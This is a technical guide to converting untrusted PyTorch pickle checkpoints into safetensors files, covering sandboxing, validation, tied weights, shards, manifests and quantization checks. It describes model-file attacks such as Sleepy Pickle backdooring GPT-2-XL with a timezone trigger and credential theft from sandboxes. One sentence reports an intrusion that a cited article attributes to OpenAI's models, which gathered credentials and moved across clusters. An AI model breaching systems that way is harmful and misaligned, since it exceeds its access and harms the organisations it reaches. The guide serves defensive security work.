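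The potential reach was large because people trusted the bot. It had made 42,657 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. An altered file could also reach users without the repository owner's approval. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* describes a change to the Transformers library that applies when a user requests safetensors from a repository that has none. The library loads the file from an open proposal or, if there is no proposal, requests one from the conversion service.

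An early version of Hugging Face's conversion script calls `torch.load` without restriction, but a copy from June 2024 restricts it with `weights_only=True`. *Pickle conversion now requires `--trust-remote-code`* (Narsil, 2024) made a related change to Hugging Face's text-generation server, which now requires that flag before it converts a pickle file.

The structure of the service changed less. In March 2026, Hugging Face's web application still read the bot's token from its environment, accepted users' tokens for private models and ran one conversion after another in the same application. Nobody had edited this part for about two years, according to the file history in Hugging Face's *safetensors/convert*. Hugging Face may have limited the token's permissions or the network in ways that the public code doesn't show. Judging by the code alone, the service's safety depends on PyTorch's restricted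 unpickler, in which researchers have since found two ways to run code.

The separate copy of `convert.py` in the safetensors library remained unrestricted for longer. Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* demonstrates a model that runs a command during conversion. The script's `-y` flag skips the prompt, and an attacker could hide the flag among the setup commands in a model's README. Checkmarx also found the same unsafe call in many of the Transformers library's conversion scripts. It advises never relying on a conversion tool to make a suspicious model safe without reviewing the model first.

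### Credentials and leftover files

Removing tokens from the worker's environment isn't enough, because a cloud machine can often request credentials over the network. Running the worker without a network connection prevents this. In 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz uploaded a pickle model that opened a remote shell when Hugging Face's Inference API loaded it. They used the shell to get credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where each machine can look up information about itself. Hugging Face fixed the issues and reports stronger isolation between the environments where models run.

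The conversion host should also have no access to other systems, and preferably no other work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion in which a malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing worker. The intruder gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the intruder as OpenAI's models. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models. The worker processed datasets rather than checkpoints, but a converter that handles strangers' files on a machine with access to other systems has the same weakness.

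Leftover files can be dangerous even when nobody approved them. Kemerer (2026), writing for the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, documents CVE-2026-80047, a flaw in the Transformers library. Transformers could download a Python file from a model's repository into a local cache before asking the user whether to trust it, and the file stayed there if the user declined. CERT/CC warns that if people reuse the cache, a later load that they do trust could run the attacker's file. Version 5.17.0 fixes this flaw, but deleting the whole worker after each job also protects against similar flaws that nobody has found yet.

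### Four separate processes

Hugging Face's script downloads, converts, checks and uploads in one process, so code that takes over any step controls all of them. A safer design separates these steps and gives each only the access it needs.

| Process | Reads | Writes | Network | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | A request for a particular version of a model | The original files and their hashes | The model site only | A read-only download token |
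| Worker | One checkpoint, read-only | One output directory | None | None |
| Validator | The worker's output | The final safetensors file | None | None |
| Signer | The final file and the job's record | A signature | The internal registry only | The signing key |

The fetcher downloads files but never unpickles them. It should use a plain download function instead of a library's model-loading function, which may import code or write to a cache. It should request an exact commit, because a publisher can replace the files behind a branch name at any time. Its access token needs only read access to the relevant repositories. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reports that Hugging Face revoked tokens that users had stored as secrets and recommended switching to tokens with narrower permissions.

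The worker starts from a fixed image that already contains its libraries, converts one checkpoint, and is then deleted. It can read the checkpoint but not change it, and it can write only to the output directory. Limits on processor time, memory, disk space and running time contain denial-of-service attacks. A controller outside the worker has to enforce these limits, since malicious code could disable a limit inside its own process. An attacker may also control the worker's log messages and exit status, so a success message doesn't prove that the conversion succeeded.

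The validator therefore starts from the output file alone:

1. Wait until the worker has stopped, so that its code can't change the file after the check.
2. Open only the expected file name, and refuse symbolic links. Otherwise, a link could make the validator publish a private model from elsewhere on the machine.
3. Check the file's size before reading it, then open it with the reference library, whose checks on the header and offsets are strict enough that the validator doesn't need its own parser.
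4. Limit the number of tensors and the length and characters of their names. If a trusted copy of the architecture is available, require exactly its names, types and shapes.
5. Report any NaNs or infinities to a reviewer instead of rejecting the file, because some models use infinities in attention masks.
6. Write a new file with a fresh header, copy the tensor bytes into it and discard the old `__metadata__`.

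Some software expects a metadata entry that names the framework. Hugging Face's script writes `"format": "pt"`, and the validator can add the same fixed text. The script also records in the metadata the names of tied weights that it left out. These names come from the untrusted checkpoint, so the validator should take them from the trusted architecture instead.

The signer hashes the final file and signs the hash together with a record of the file's source, the original files' hashes and the converter's version. It doesn't parse the tensors. The registry accepts only files with a valid signature. Although the validator decides which files get signed, it shouldn't hold the key. That way, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the validator may get one bad file signed, but can't take the key and sign others later.

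### Memory, disk and time

The limits should be close to what an honest conversion needs. For a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the tensors take up:

```
7,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 14 GB
```

Hugging Face's script loads the whole checkpoint, saves the new file, and then loads that file to compare it with the original tensors, which are still in memory. With both copies of a 14 GB checkpoint fully in memory, the script needs 28 GB, so a 32 GB limit leaves some room for Python and PyTorch. Large models often come in several files, which the script converts one at a time. If the same model comes as a 10 GB file and a 4 GB file, peak memory use falls to about 20 GB.

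A static converter needs much less memory if it copies one tensor at a time. In a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word pieces, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers, the table of these vectors is usually one of the largest tensors. It takes 262 MB at 16 bits per number.

The pipeline needs 42 GB of disk space, with 14 GB each for the original, the worker's output and the validator's final file. It can delete the first two copies afterwards. The worker writes only one of the three, so 15 GB is enough for its output directory. A converter that changes 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones, as pt-loader 0.1.1 does, needs twice as much space for its output.

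Time limits can be short too. At 500 MB a second, reading or writing 14 GB takes 28 seconds. Hugging Face's script reads the data twice and writes it once, which takes about a minute and a half, so a 15-minute limit is generous. A checkpoint with optimizer data will need higher limits, which the controller can set from the size of the download. `torch.save` doesn't compress its archives, so a file that expands greatly is suspicious.

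### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

Sandboxes differ mainly in what they share with the host. A Linux program uses system calls to open files or allocate memory through the kernel, the core of the operating system. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) reports roughly 340 of these calls, with tens of millions of lines of kernel code behind them. An attacker who finds a flaw in that code may be able to escape the sandbox.

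| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What an attacker needs to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The kernel; Docker's default filter still allows about 300 system calls | A flaw in the kernel or the container software |
| gVisor | The kernel, but only through about 70 system calls made by gVisor itself | A flaw in gVisor, then a way out through those calls |
| MicroVM | The processor's virtualization features and a small program that emulates devices | A flaw in either |

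A container hides the host's files and processes from a program but runs it on the host's own kernel. The software that sets up the container can also fail. In January 2024 a flaw in runc, the program that starts most containers, gave containers access to the host's files, and researchers found three more ways to escape in 2025. Docker's `--privileged` option weakens the isolation further by removing the system-call filter and other restrictions.

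gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary process written in Go, a language with memory protections, and it handles most system calls itself. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own complete kernel, which the processor separates from the host's memory.

The data company Snowflake, which runs its customers' Python code, moved from a list of permitted system calls to gVisor because some Python packages needed calls that were too dangerous to allow, and because the list took constant work to maintain (*Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor*, 2026). Under gVisor, memory-intensive Python programs used more than 500 times as many separate memory areas as before, which exceeded a Linux limit and crashed the sandbox. Another bug crashed a forecasting package. Snowflake fixed both problems,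 but converters also use a lot of memory, so an organisation should test gVisor with its largest checkpoints.

shayon.dev considers either gVisor or a microVM defensible for untrusted code, and a container suitable only for code that someone has reviewed. The extra startup time of a virtual machine matters to a platform that launches thousands of sandboxes, but not to an organisation that converts a few models a day. A virtual machine that exists for one job is therefore the better choice when a conversion has to run the file's own code. gVisor is a reasonable choice for static extraction and restricted loading.

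With Docker and gVisor, a worker for the 7-billion-parameter model could start like this:

```
docker run --rm --runtime=runsc --network=none \
  --read-only --user=65534 --cap-drop=ALL \
  --security-opt=no-new-privileges \
  --cpus=4 --memory=32g --memory-swap=32g --pids-limit=128 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/0001/in,dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/0001/out,dst=/out \
  converter:1.0
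```

The option `--runtime=runsc` selects gVisor, and `--network=none` leaves the worker without a network connection. The next two lines make the image read-only and remove administrative powers. The command does not limit running time or the size of the output directory. The controller therefore has to kill the container when its time is up, and the output directory should be on its own small file system.

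A microVM often writes its output to a virtual disk rather than a shared directory. The host shouldn't mount that disk, because its kernel would then parse a file system that the attacker may have crafted. The worker can instead write the safetensors file to the disk as raw bytes, without a file system.

### Why the worker shouldn't have a GPU

Conversion moves bytes from one layout to another and does almost no arithmetic, so it seldom benefits from a GPU. Hugging Face's script loads every tensor into main memory, which also works for checkpoints saved on a GPU.

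If the worker has access to a GPU, malicious code could also escape through the GPU's driver, a large program that runs partly in the host's kernel and accepts commands from the worker. Perot (2023), in *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, recommends gVisor for pickled models but points out that the driver and the hardware, not gVisor, enforce isolation on the GPU. At the time, gVisor also supported only certain driver versions, which can delay security updates. Among microVM programs, Firecracker leaves out direct GPU access to stay small, while Cloud Hypervisor supports it.

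Some later steps, such as certain kinds of quantization, need a GPU. They can run as a separate job that starts from the validated safetensors file, so the pickle program never reaches the GPU machine.

### Scanning before conversion

HiddenLayer's researchers call sandboxing "a great first step" but argue that arbitrary code shouldn't run in an application that performs an important service, even in a sandbox. They recommend scanning every model before doing anything else with it. This advice is sound, although HiddenLayer sells a model scanner and so has an interest in giving it.

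Scanning stops many crude attacks before they reach the worker and adds little overhead. It also preserves evidence that a checkpoint is malicious, which conversion would destroy. Without that evidence, a malicious checkpoint can come out of the pipeline as an ordinary safetensors file, and staff would then use weights from someone who had tried to attack them. If a reviewer confirms that a file is malicious, the organisation should reject the model, even though static extraction could still recover its tensors.

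Isolation is still necessary because scanners miss some malicious files. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a stricter scanner that checks a file's imports against an allowlist. But an allowlist can't rule out flaws in the software that loads the file, so a clean result doesn't justify loosening the worker's restrictions. The scanner also parses untrusted files, so it should run in a similar sandbox.

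### What a hostile file still controls

Even with perfect isolation, if the file's code runs in the worker, it can write any tensors to the output, including those of a backdoored version of the expected model. HiddenLayer's examples are a model that lets someone bypass facial recognition and one that generates disinformation. If the output has the right tensor names, types and shapes, it would pass the validator. The signer would also sign it, because a signature shows which pipeline produced the file, not how the model behaves.

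Static extraction is safer here because no code from the file can replace the tensors during conversion. An organisation that has to run the code can extract the stored tensors separately and compare them with the output. Neither method detects a backdoor that was in the weights when the publisher saved them.

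## Checking that the converted tensors match the original

A converted file can match either the tensor data stored in the checkpoint or the tensors in memory after loading. These are the same for an ordinary state dict, but they differ if code in the checkpoint changes the weights during loading. An organisation therefore has to decide which of the two the converted file should match before it can check a conversion.

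### Stored bytes and loaded objects

*Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (Trail of Bits, 2024) describes Sleepy Pickle, an attack that adds code to a harmless model's pickle program but leaves the stored weights unchanged. When someone loads the file, the code alters the model in memory. It can overwrite some of the weights or replace the model's methods with versions that tamper with inputs and outputs.

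The researchers demonstrated the attack on GPT-2-XL, an older language model. They used a modified version of ROME, a method for editing individual facts in a model, to compute a patch that made GPT-2-XL claim that drinking bleach cures the flu. Such an attack can add less than 0.1% to the file size because it changes only a small part of the weights. The code also checked the computer's timezone before applying the patch, so an attacker could target victims in one region.

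Converting such a file by static extraction copies the original, harmless weights. PyTorch's restricted unpickler should reject the file. An unrestricted load followed by a save gives the worst result, because it writes the altered weights to a safetensors file and makes the change permanent. Safetensors can't store any replaced methods, so they are lost, along with the evidence of how the weights changed.

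The stored bytes are therefore the right reference to compare against for nearly all conversions. The loaded object is the right one only if trusted code has to compute the weights, as with a library's own compressed format.

To look for this kind of tampering, a reviewer can have one isolated worker extract the stored tensors, another load the file without restriction, and a third process compare the results. For the GPT-2-XL file, a few tensors would differ and the rest would match, which would be hard to explain without tampering. Trail of Bits point out that a static comparison can't detect the attack, but this one can because it includes the result of loading. A match doesn't prove that the file is harmless, because the code might stay inactive in a worker whose clock is set to the wrong timezone. The comparison also requires running hostile code on purpose, so it is better suited to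 investigating a suspicious file than to routine conversion.

The converted tensors can also differ from the original when the model is harmless, because the Transformers library can change tensors during loading. According to Hugging Face, it may fuse two stored weights into one, stack the weights of many small expert networks into a single tensor, replace an old name such as `LayerNorm.gamma` with `LayerNorm.weight`, or unpack quantized weights. These changes happen after `torch.load` has finished, so a reviewer can avoid most of these false alarms by comparing the dictionary that `torch.load` returns instead of the finished model.

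### Levels of equality

"The same weights" can mean several things, and a check at one level can miss a difference at another.

| Level | What has to match | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Names, shapes and data types | Any change to the numbers |
| Bytes | Each tensor's bytes, in a standard order | Whether tensors share a storage |
| Values | Each number, compared arithmetically | A changed data type or the sign of a zero |
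| Sharing | Which names refer to the same storage | Any change to the numbers |
| Outputs | The model's answers to test inputs | Changes that the test inputs don't reveal |

A lossless conversion has to match in structure and bytes. Safetensors can't represent sharing, so the organisation has to record it separately.

Matching outputs are weak evidence that the tensors are equal. Trail of Bits designed their patch to leave the rest of GPT-2-XL's knowledge intact, so a test without medical questions would probably have missed it. Comparing outputs also requires running the original model, which the conversion was meant to avoid. It is still useful for finding mistakes in the loading code.

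Comparing bytes is a better test than comparing values because NaN is not equal to itself and minus zero is equal to zero. PyTorch's *torch.equal* also ignores data types, according to its documentation. The examples below show bytes in the order that safetensors uses.

| Comparison | `torch.equal` | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and −0, both 32-bit floating-point | Equal | `00 00 00 00` and `00 00 00 80`: different |
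| NaN and an exact copy | Different | `00 00 C0 7F` twice: the same |
| 1 as a 32-bit integer and as a 32-bit floating-point number | Equal | `01 00 00 00` and `00 00 80 3F`: different |

A converter that relies on `torch.equal` rejects a perfect copy of any tensor that contains a NaN, and it accepts a changed data type. PyTorch recommends `torch.testing.assert_close` for more thorough checks, but that function tolerates small differences by default, so it suits lossy conversions better. A changed sign on a zero will rarely affect a model's output, but it does show that the converter did something other than copy the data.

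Before comparing bytes, the checker has to pack both tensors row by row with the least significant byte first. PyTorch checkpoints have recorded their byte order only since version 2.1, so PyTorch assumes that older files use the byte order of the machine loading them. The checker also has to compare shapes and data types, since the same 24 bytes could be a 2 × 3 matrix or a 3 × 2 one.

Hashes save the checker from holding two copies of a model in memory. PyTorch document a way to read a checkpoint's tensor records without loading the numbers, using fake tensors that also give each storage's position in the file. A short script can then hash the bytes directly:

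```python
import hashlib
import torch
from torch._subclasses.fake_tensor import FakeTensorMode

with FakeTensorMode():
    records = torch.load(path, weights_only=True)

hashes = {}
with open(path, "rb") as f:
    for name, t in records.items():
        if not t.is_contiguous():
            raise ValueError(f"{name} needs packing first")
        start = t.untyped_storage()._checkpoint_offset
        f.seek(start + t.storage_offset() * t.element_size())
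        data = f.read(t.numel() * t.element_size())
        hashes[name] = (str(t.dtype), tuple(t.shape), hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest())
```

The script works for a plain state dict in the newer zip layout. It should run in an isolated worker, and a production version should also check that each tensor lies within its storage. Hashing the converted file is simpler because the safetensors header lists every tensor's position.

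### What Hugging Face's script checks

Many people check their conversions with whatever Hugging Face's `convert.py` does. In the forum thread *bin to safetensors without publishing it on hub?*, for instance, a user describes copying the script and calling its `convert_file` function directly. As of March 2026, Hugging Face's version of that function works as follows:

1. Load the checkpoint with `weights_only=True`. If it has an entry called `state_dict`, keep only that entry.
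2. Find tensors that share a storage, keep one name from each group, and note the others in the metadata.
3. Pack the remaining tensors row by row and save them.
4. Stop if the new file is more than 1% larger than the old one.
5. Load the new file and compare each tensor with the one in memory, using `torch.equal`.

The last step is a good test of whether the library wrote the file correctly, because it would detect a truncated file or a tensor saved under the wrong name. The other safeguards provide less protection than they appear to.

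The size check only detects growth. It calculates:

```
(new size − old size) / old size > 0.01
```

A file that loses half its data in conversion has a relative size change of −0.5, which is below the 0.01 limit, so it passes the check. Hugging Face may have left out a lower limit on purpose, because some correct conversions shrink a file considerably.

The final comparison covers only the names that the script kept, so it doesn't check that the dropped names were duplicates. It also ignores anything outside the `state_dict` entry. Some training programs store a second, averaged set of weights outside that entry, which may be the set that the publisher recommends. The script doesn't record that it used only `state_dict`.

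The script still contains a function that would help, `create_diff`, which compares the lists of missing and unexpected names from loading the old and new files, but nothing calls it. The text accompanying each proposed conversion describes the new file as "equivalent" to the old one and relies on the demonstration widgets on the model's page to show that it works.

All these checks run in the process that opened the pickle, so hostile code can disable them, as HiddenLayer did with the size check. The restricted load makes this much harder, but an organisation can avoid relying on it by using two workers. One converts the checkpoint. The other, preferably with a different parser, reads the same checkpoint and outputs only a list of tensor names, types, shapes and hashes. The validator computes its own hashes of the tensors in the converted file and compares the results with the list. An attacker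 would then have to exploit both workers and make their outputs match.

### Tensors that share a storage

Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* gives an example of a model with two names, `a` and `b`, for the same layer. The layer has a 100 × 100 weight matrix and 100 biases, so its numbers take up:

```
(100 × 100 + 100) × 4 bytes = 40,400 bytes
```

The state dict has four entries, but `torch.save` stores each shared tensor once, so the file is about 41 kB. Writing every entry separately would produce a file of about 80 kB, which the size check would reject. Catching such files is probably the check's main use.

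In another example, someone creates a 100 × 100 matrix of zeros and saves only its first row. The row needs 400 bytes, but `torch.save` writes the matrix's whole storage, so the file is again about 41 kB. Conversion to safetensors keeps only the row, which shrinks the file by almost 99%. This still counts as lossless because the discarded bytes belong to no tensor in the checkpoint.

When several tensors share a storage, `convert.py` keeps one that covers all of it and drops the others. This is correct if the tensors are identical, but tensors that share a storage can differ. In PyTorch's example, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and another holds only the even ones. The script would keep the first tensor and record the second as another name for it. A matrix and its transpose cause the same problem, and if the matrix is square, checking the restored tensor's shape won't reveal the error.

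Such overlaps are uncommon in published models, but they are easy to handle. A converter should treat two names as duplicates only if their tensors have the same storage, offset, shape, stride and data type. Otherwise it should write both tensors.

### How dropped names come back

After a converter drops a duplicate name, the loading software must match that name to the tensor it referred to. If a name is missing from the file, Hugging Face's `load_model` function checks whether the model's own code already makes that tensor share memory with one that did load, and reports an error only if it doesn't. Plain `load_state_dict` has no such check and reports every dropped name as missing.

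Hugging Face's text-generation server was already writing dropped tensor names to the metadata, but it ignored them when loading until the change *Automatically map deduplicated safetensors weights to their original values* made it look up the surviving copy. Since dmahurin (2024), *Assume tied weights if lm_head/output weights is missing*, llama.cpp has instead assumed that a model with no output layer reuses its input embeddings. Hugging Face's *Torch API* warns that the metadata isn't enough to recover the whole sharing structure. Files from an early version of Hugging Face's `convert.py` lack even that metadata, because the script deleted duplicate names without recording them.

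Choosing the wrong name to keep can ruin a model. Many language models use one matrix both for the input embeddings, `model.embed_tokens.weight`, and for the output layer, `lm_head.weight`. Suppose that a converter keeps the alphabetically first name, `lm_head.weight`, and that the loader takes the embeddings as the main copy:

1. The loader finds no embeddings in the file and fills them with fresh random numbers.
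2. It ties the output layer to the embeddings, which replaces the correct weights with the random ones.
3. The model loads, perhaps with a warning, and produces nonsense.

Every tensor in the file is correct in this case. According to Hugging Face, the Transformers loader initialises missing tensors, then ties weights, then reports what was missing. Whether it preserves the surviving copy depends on the model and the version.

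`convert.py` tries to prevent this by looking up which names the model's Transformers class treats as duplicates. To find the class, it downloads `config.json`. If the download or any other part of the lookup fails, the script continues with an empty list and no warning. The download always fails in a worker without a network connection, so the alphabetical rule applies. Users who call `convert_file` directly also skip the lookup.

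Hugging Face's own tools may keep different names for the same tensor. Hugging Face's *Serialization* describes a newer function, `save_torch_state_dict`, that by default drops the alphabetically first name, the one `convert.py` keeps. Both behave predictably if the caller provides the list of names to discard. An organisation should take that list from its trusted copy of the architecture.

It can also avoid the choice by storing a copy under every name, as pt-loader does. This uses more disk space, but any loader will find the name it looks for. However, the copies can differ. In *Fix weights by putting the right value in `lm_head.weight`*, sgugger proposed a repair for models whose files had different values for two tied layers, probably because of a bug in an earlier conversion script. The models worked as long as Transformers tied the layers after loading, which replaced the wrong values.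 When the library began to tie them before loading, it could use the wrong copy, and the models stopped generating properly. A faithful conversion would have preserved this fault, but the validator can detect it by checking that tensors the architecture ties have identical hashes.

A correctly converted model can still produce bad output. In early 2026, Ministral-3-3B-Instruct-2512 produced gibberish in Transformers although nothing was wrong with its weights. Hugging Face's *Fix lm_head weight tying in Mistral3ForConditionalGeneration* explains that the model's configuration had two settings for tied weights, one nested inside the other, and the library read only the outer one. If the converted tensors' hashes match the source, a team can rule out the conversion and look for the fault in the loading code.

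### Unusual tensors

Safetensors accepts only dense tensors packed row by row, so a converter has to rearrange or split some others.

Packing strided tensors row by row can affect speed but not correctness, according to Hugging Face. An attacker can set a tensor's strides to zero so that every element points to the same number. A tensor with one stored 4-byte number and a shape of 1,000,000 × 1,000 would expand to 4 GB when packed, so the converter should calculate the packed size before allocating memory.

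**Sparse tensors.** A sparse 10,000 × 10,000 matrix with 1,000 non-zero elements takes about 20 kB to store as 32-bit values with 64-bit row and column positions, but 400 MB as a dense matrix. The converter can write the values and positions as two ordinary tensors and record the full shape in the manifest. PyTorch warns that code which builds a sparse tensor from untrusted positions might read or write outside its memory, so the validator should check that every position lies within the shape.

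**Complex tensors.** Version 0.7.0 of the safetensors library has a type for complex numbers with 32-bit parts but not for those with 64-bit parts, which a converter can store as real tensors with an extra dimension of size two. PyTorch may conjugate a complex tensor (reverse the sign of its imaginary parts) by setting a flag and leaving the bytes unchanged. `torch.save` writes the flag in the tensor's record, and a static parser that ignores it will read the imaginary parts with the wrong sign.

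**Sub-byte tensors**

Three 4-bit numbers take up 12 bits, which is not a whole number of bytes. Hugging Face's library returns an error when an operation would need an unaligned read. Many quantization tools avoid this by packing several small numbers into each ordinary integer. A converter can copy a packed tensor like any other, but the tensor is useless without the unpacking instructions in the model's configuration.

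### Checkpoints in several files

Publishers often split a large model into files called shards, with a JSON index that maps each tensor's name to the file that contains it. One such index, in *Delete folder huggingface with huggingface_hub*, lists a total size of 65,527,752,704 bytes for a model in 14 files. It maps the embeddings to the fifth file and the output layer to the eleventh.

`convert.py` converts each shard separately and then copies the old index, changing only the file names. If the script dropped a duplicate tensor name, the new index still lists it, so a loader may look for a tensor that isn't there. The script also downloads the index from the version the user requested but the shards from the repository's default version. If the publisher changed the weights between those versions, the result mixes the two and still passes every check, because the script compares each converted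 shard only with its original. Downloading all the files from one exact commit prevents this mixing.

The converter may also split the model into different shards from the original. Hugging Face's function fills shards in tensor order, without packing them as tightly as possible. With a 10 GB limit, tensors of 6, 6, 2, 6, 2 and 2 GB end up in shards of 6, 8 and 10 GB. The function deletes old shards from its output directory before saving, so that directory should never hold the originals.

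The validator should compare the model as a whole. It reads the headers of all the shards and checks that each name occurs in exactly one file, that the index lists the same names and files, and that the tensor sizes add up to the stated total. The simplest approach is to write a new index from the headers and ignore the publisher's, which is untrusted like the checkpoint.

### The conversion manifest

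The organisation should keep the evidence for each conversion in a manifest, a small file that the signer signs together with the weights. For the model with two names for one layer, it could look like this, with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "source": {
    "repository": "example/two-layers",
    "commit": "4f1c...",
    "files": {"pytorch_model.bin": "9a07..."}
  },
  "converter": {
    "image": "converter:1.0",
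    "method": "static extraction",
    "safetensors": "0.8.0"
  },
  "output": {"model.safetensors": "c3d2..."},
  "tensors": {
    "a.weight": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [100, 100], "sha256": "5be1..."},
    "a.bias": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [100], "sha256": "e870..."}
  },
  "dropped": {"b.weight": "a.weight", "b.bias": "a.bias"},
  "left_out": ["optimizer", "epoch"],
  "strict_load": {"missing": [], "unexpected": []}
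}
```

The source hash identifies the exact file the organisation converted, and the versions let someone repeat the job if a bug turns up in a tool. The `left_out` list names everything the converter discarded. The validator's limits on tensor names should apply to these names too.

If someone edits a file's metadata or splits it into different shards, the file's hash changes but the hashes of its individual tensors don't. *llama-gguf-hash* describes a tool that llama.cpp's developers wrote for this reason, which can hash each tensor in a GGUF file and check the results against a manifest. The tool's default hash, xxh64, is fast but doesn't protect against deliberate forgery, so an organisation should select SHA-256.

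Saving a model again as a pickle and comparing file hashes is even less reliable. In the forum thread *Why does the hash value of models change everytime I save it?*, a user loaded one file twice, saved both copies, and found that the original and both copies all had different hashes. The hashes differed because PyTorch used memory addresses as identifiers in the file. PyTorch's *Ensure torch.save() deterministic output* replaced them with predictable identifiers, but anyone still using an old version will see the same problem.

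The manifest's last entry comes from a loading test. A process that has never opened the pickle builds an untrained model from the trusted architecture and loads the converted file into it:

```python
from safetensors.torch import load_model

missing, unexpected = load_model(trusted_model, "model.safetensors", strict=True)
assert not missing and not unexpected
```

In strict mode, `load_model` fails if the file lacks a tensor the model needs or contains one the model doesn't use. It accepts a file without the dropped names `b.weight` and `b.bias` only if the trusted model shares the layer.

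Staff may later load the weights with a less strict library that gives missing parameters random values, so the organisation should test loading with that library too. A simple test is to load the model twice with different random seeds and compare the hashes of its parameters. Any parameter whose hash differs didn't come from the file. The test can miss layers that always start from the same values, such as normalisation weights set to one, so the library's report of missing names must also be empty.

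## Conversions that change the numbers or the computation graph

Staff can't always use the safetensors file directly. A laptop may have too little memory for the full weights, and a production system may need an ONNX graph. Converting the file for these uses changes the numbers, the computation or both, so the output won't match the source byte for byte even if the converter worked correctly.

A lower-precision file holds rounded numbers by design. An ONNX exporter can keep the weights unchanged but restructure the computation that uses them. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of finding the largest number in each row, which takes one operation in PyTorch and two in ONNX. The exporter may also merge neighbouring operations, so some of the original tensors may have no counterpart in the exported file.

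### Rounding four numbers by hand

The bfloat16 type keeps the sign and exponent of a 32-bit float but only 7 of its 23 fraction bits. Between 0.5 and 1, its values are 1/256 apart, so 0.60, which is 153.6/256, rounds to 154/256, or 0.6015625.

The common 4-bit GGUF types work on blocks of 32 weights. As Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mind the Gap*, each block has a scale and a minimum, and each weight becomes a whole-number code from 0 to 15:

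```
restored value = code × scale + minimum
```

Suppose a block has only four weights: −0.30, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.60. The simplest choice is a minimum of −0.30 and a scale of 0.90 / 15 = 0.06. The weight 0.10 is then (0.10 + 0.30) / 0.06 = 6.67 steps above the minimum. This rounds to the code 7, which converts back to 7 × 0.06 − 0.30 = 0.12.

| Original | bfloat16 | Error | 4-bit code | Restored | Error |
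|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.30078 | −0.00078 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.02002 | +0.00002 | 5 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.10010 | +0.00010 | 7 | 0.12 | +0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.60156 | +0.00156 | 15 | 0.60 | 0 |

The bfloat16 error is at most about 0.4% of the number. The 4-bit error depends on the range of the block and can be as large as half the scale, so a small weight like 0.02 can be rounded to zero. One outlier increases the error. If the largest weight were 6.00, the scale would be 0.42, and 0.02 and 0.10 would both become 0.12.

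llama.cpp's quantizer reduces the error by trying several scales and keeping the best one. It also rounds the scales and minimums themselves, in groups of 256 weights, so the errors in a real file differ somewhat from these.

### Comparing bytes with a second conversion

Byte comparison can still check one conversion against another. A bfloat16 cast has only one correct result under a given rounding rule, so a second program that applies the same rule should produce the same bytes.

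Quantized GGUF files are harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none contained enough information about the build environment to rebuild its file exactly. The environment matters because some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. This can change which scale the quantizer picks, and therefore the bytes it writes.

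Liu and Tsai still tried to rebuild the files for four repositories. They could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files from the published information alone. Once they supplied the compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each tensor, they matched seven of eight quantized files on x86 processors and five of eight on ARM. One compiler setting gave identical output on every platform they tested and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.06%.

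An organisation that makes its own GGUF files can record the quantizer's version, the compiler and its settings, the processor type and the precision of each tensor in the manifest. If the quantizer used an importance matrix (statistics on which weights matter most, gathered by running the model on sample text), the organisation should keep the matrix itself, because Liu and Tsai's recomputed matrix didn't match the original. A successful rebuild confirms that the quantizer ran as recorded, but not that the model still works well.

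### A test ladder

An organisation can find out how much the model has changed by running a series of tests, starting with the easiest and ending with the most realistic.

| Test | Measure | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Tensors | Relative error of each restored tensor | Wrong scales, scrambled or swapped weights |
| Layers | Difference in each layer's output for the same input | The layer where a fault begins |
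| Outputs | Maximum difference, KL divergence, top-1 agreement | Changes in what the model predicts |
| Tasks | Scores on the organisation's own work | Changes that matter to users |

A tensor's relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the tensor, both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. For the four weights above, it is 0.26% in bfloat16 and 4.2% in the 4-bit form. A tensor whose relative error is far above that of similar tensors needs a closer look.

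Comparing each layer's output as the original and converted models run is misleading, because a late layer inherits the errors of all the earlier ones. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) isolates each layer's own error by giving both versions of the layer the same input, taken from the quantized model. The method is part of a defence against tampered models, but it is just as useful for locating a converter fault.

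**Outputs.** A model's raw output scores, called logits, determine the probability of each possible answer. The maximum difference between two sets of logits is easy to calculate but says little about the effect on the answers. KL divergence compares the probabilities *p* from the original with the probabilities *q* from the converted model:

```
KL = sum of p × ln(p / q)
```

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs for which both models rank the same answer first. It doesn't always track KL divergence. If the probabilities of two answers change from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the top answer changes, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If they change from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037, but the top answer stays the same.

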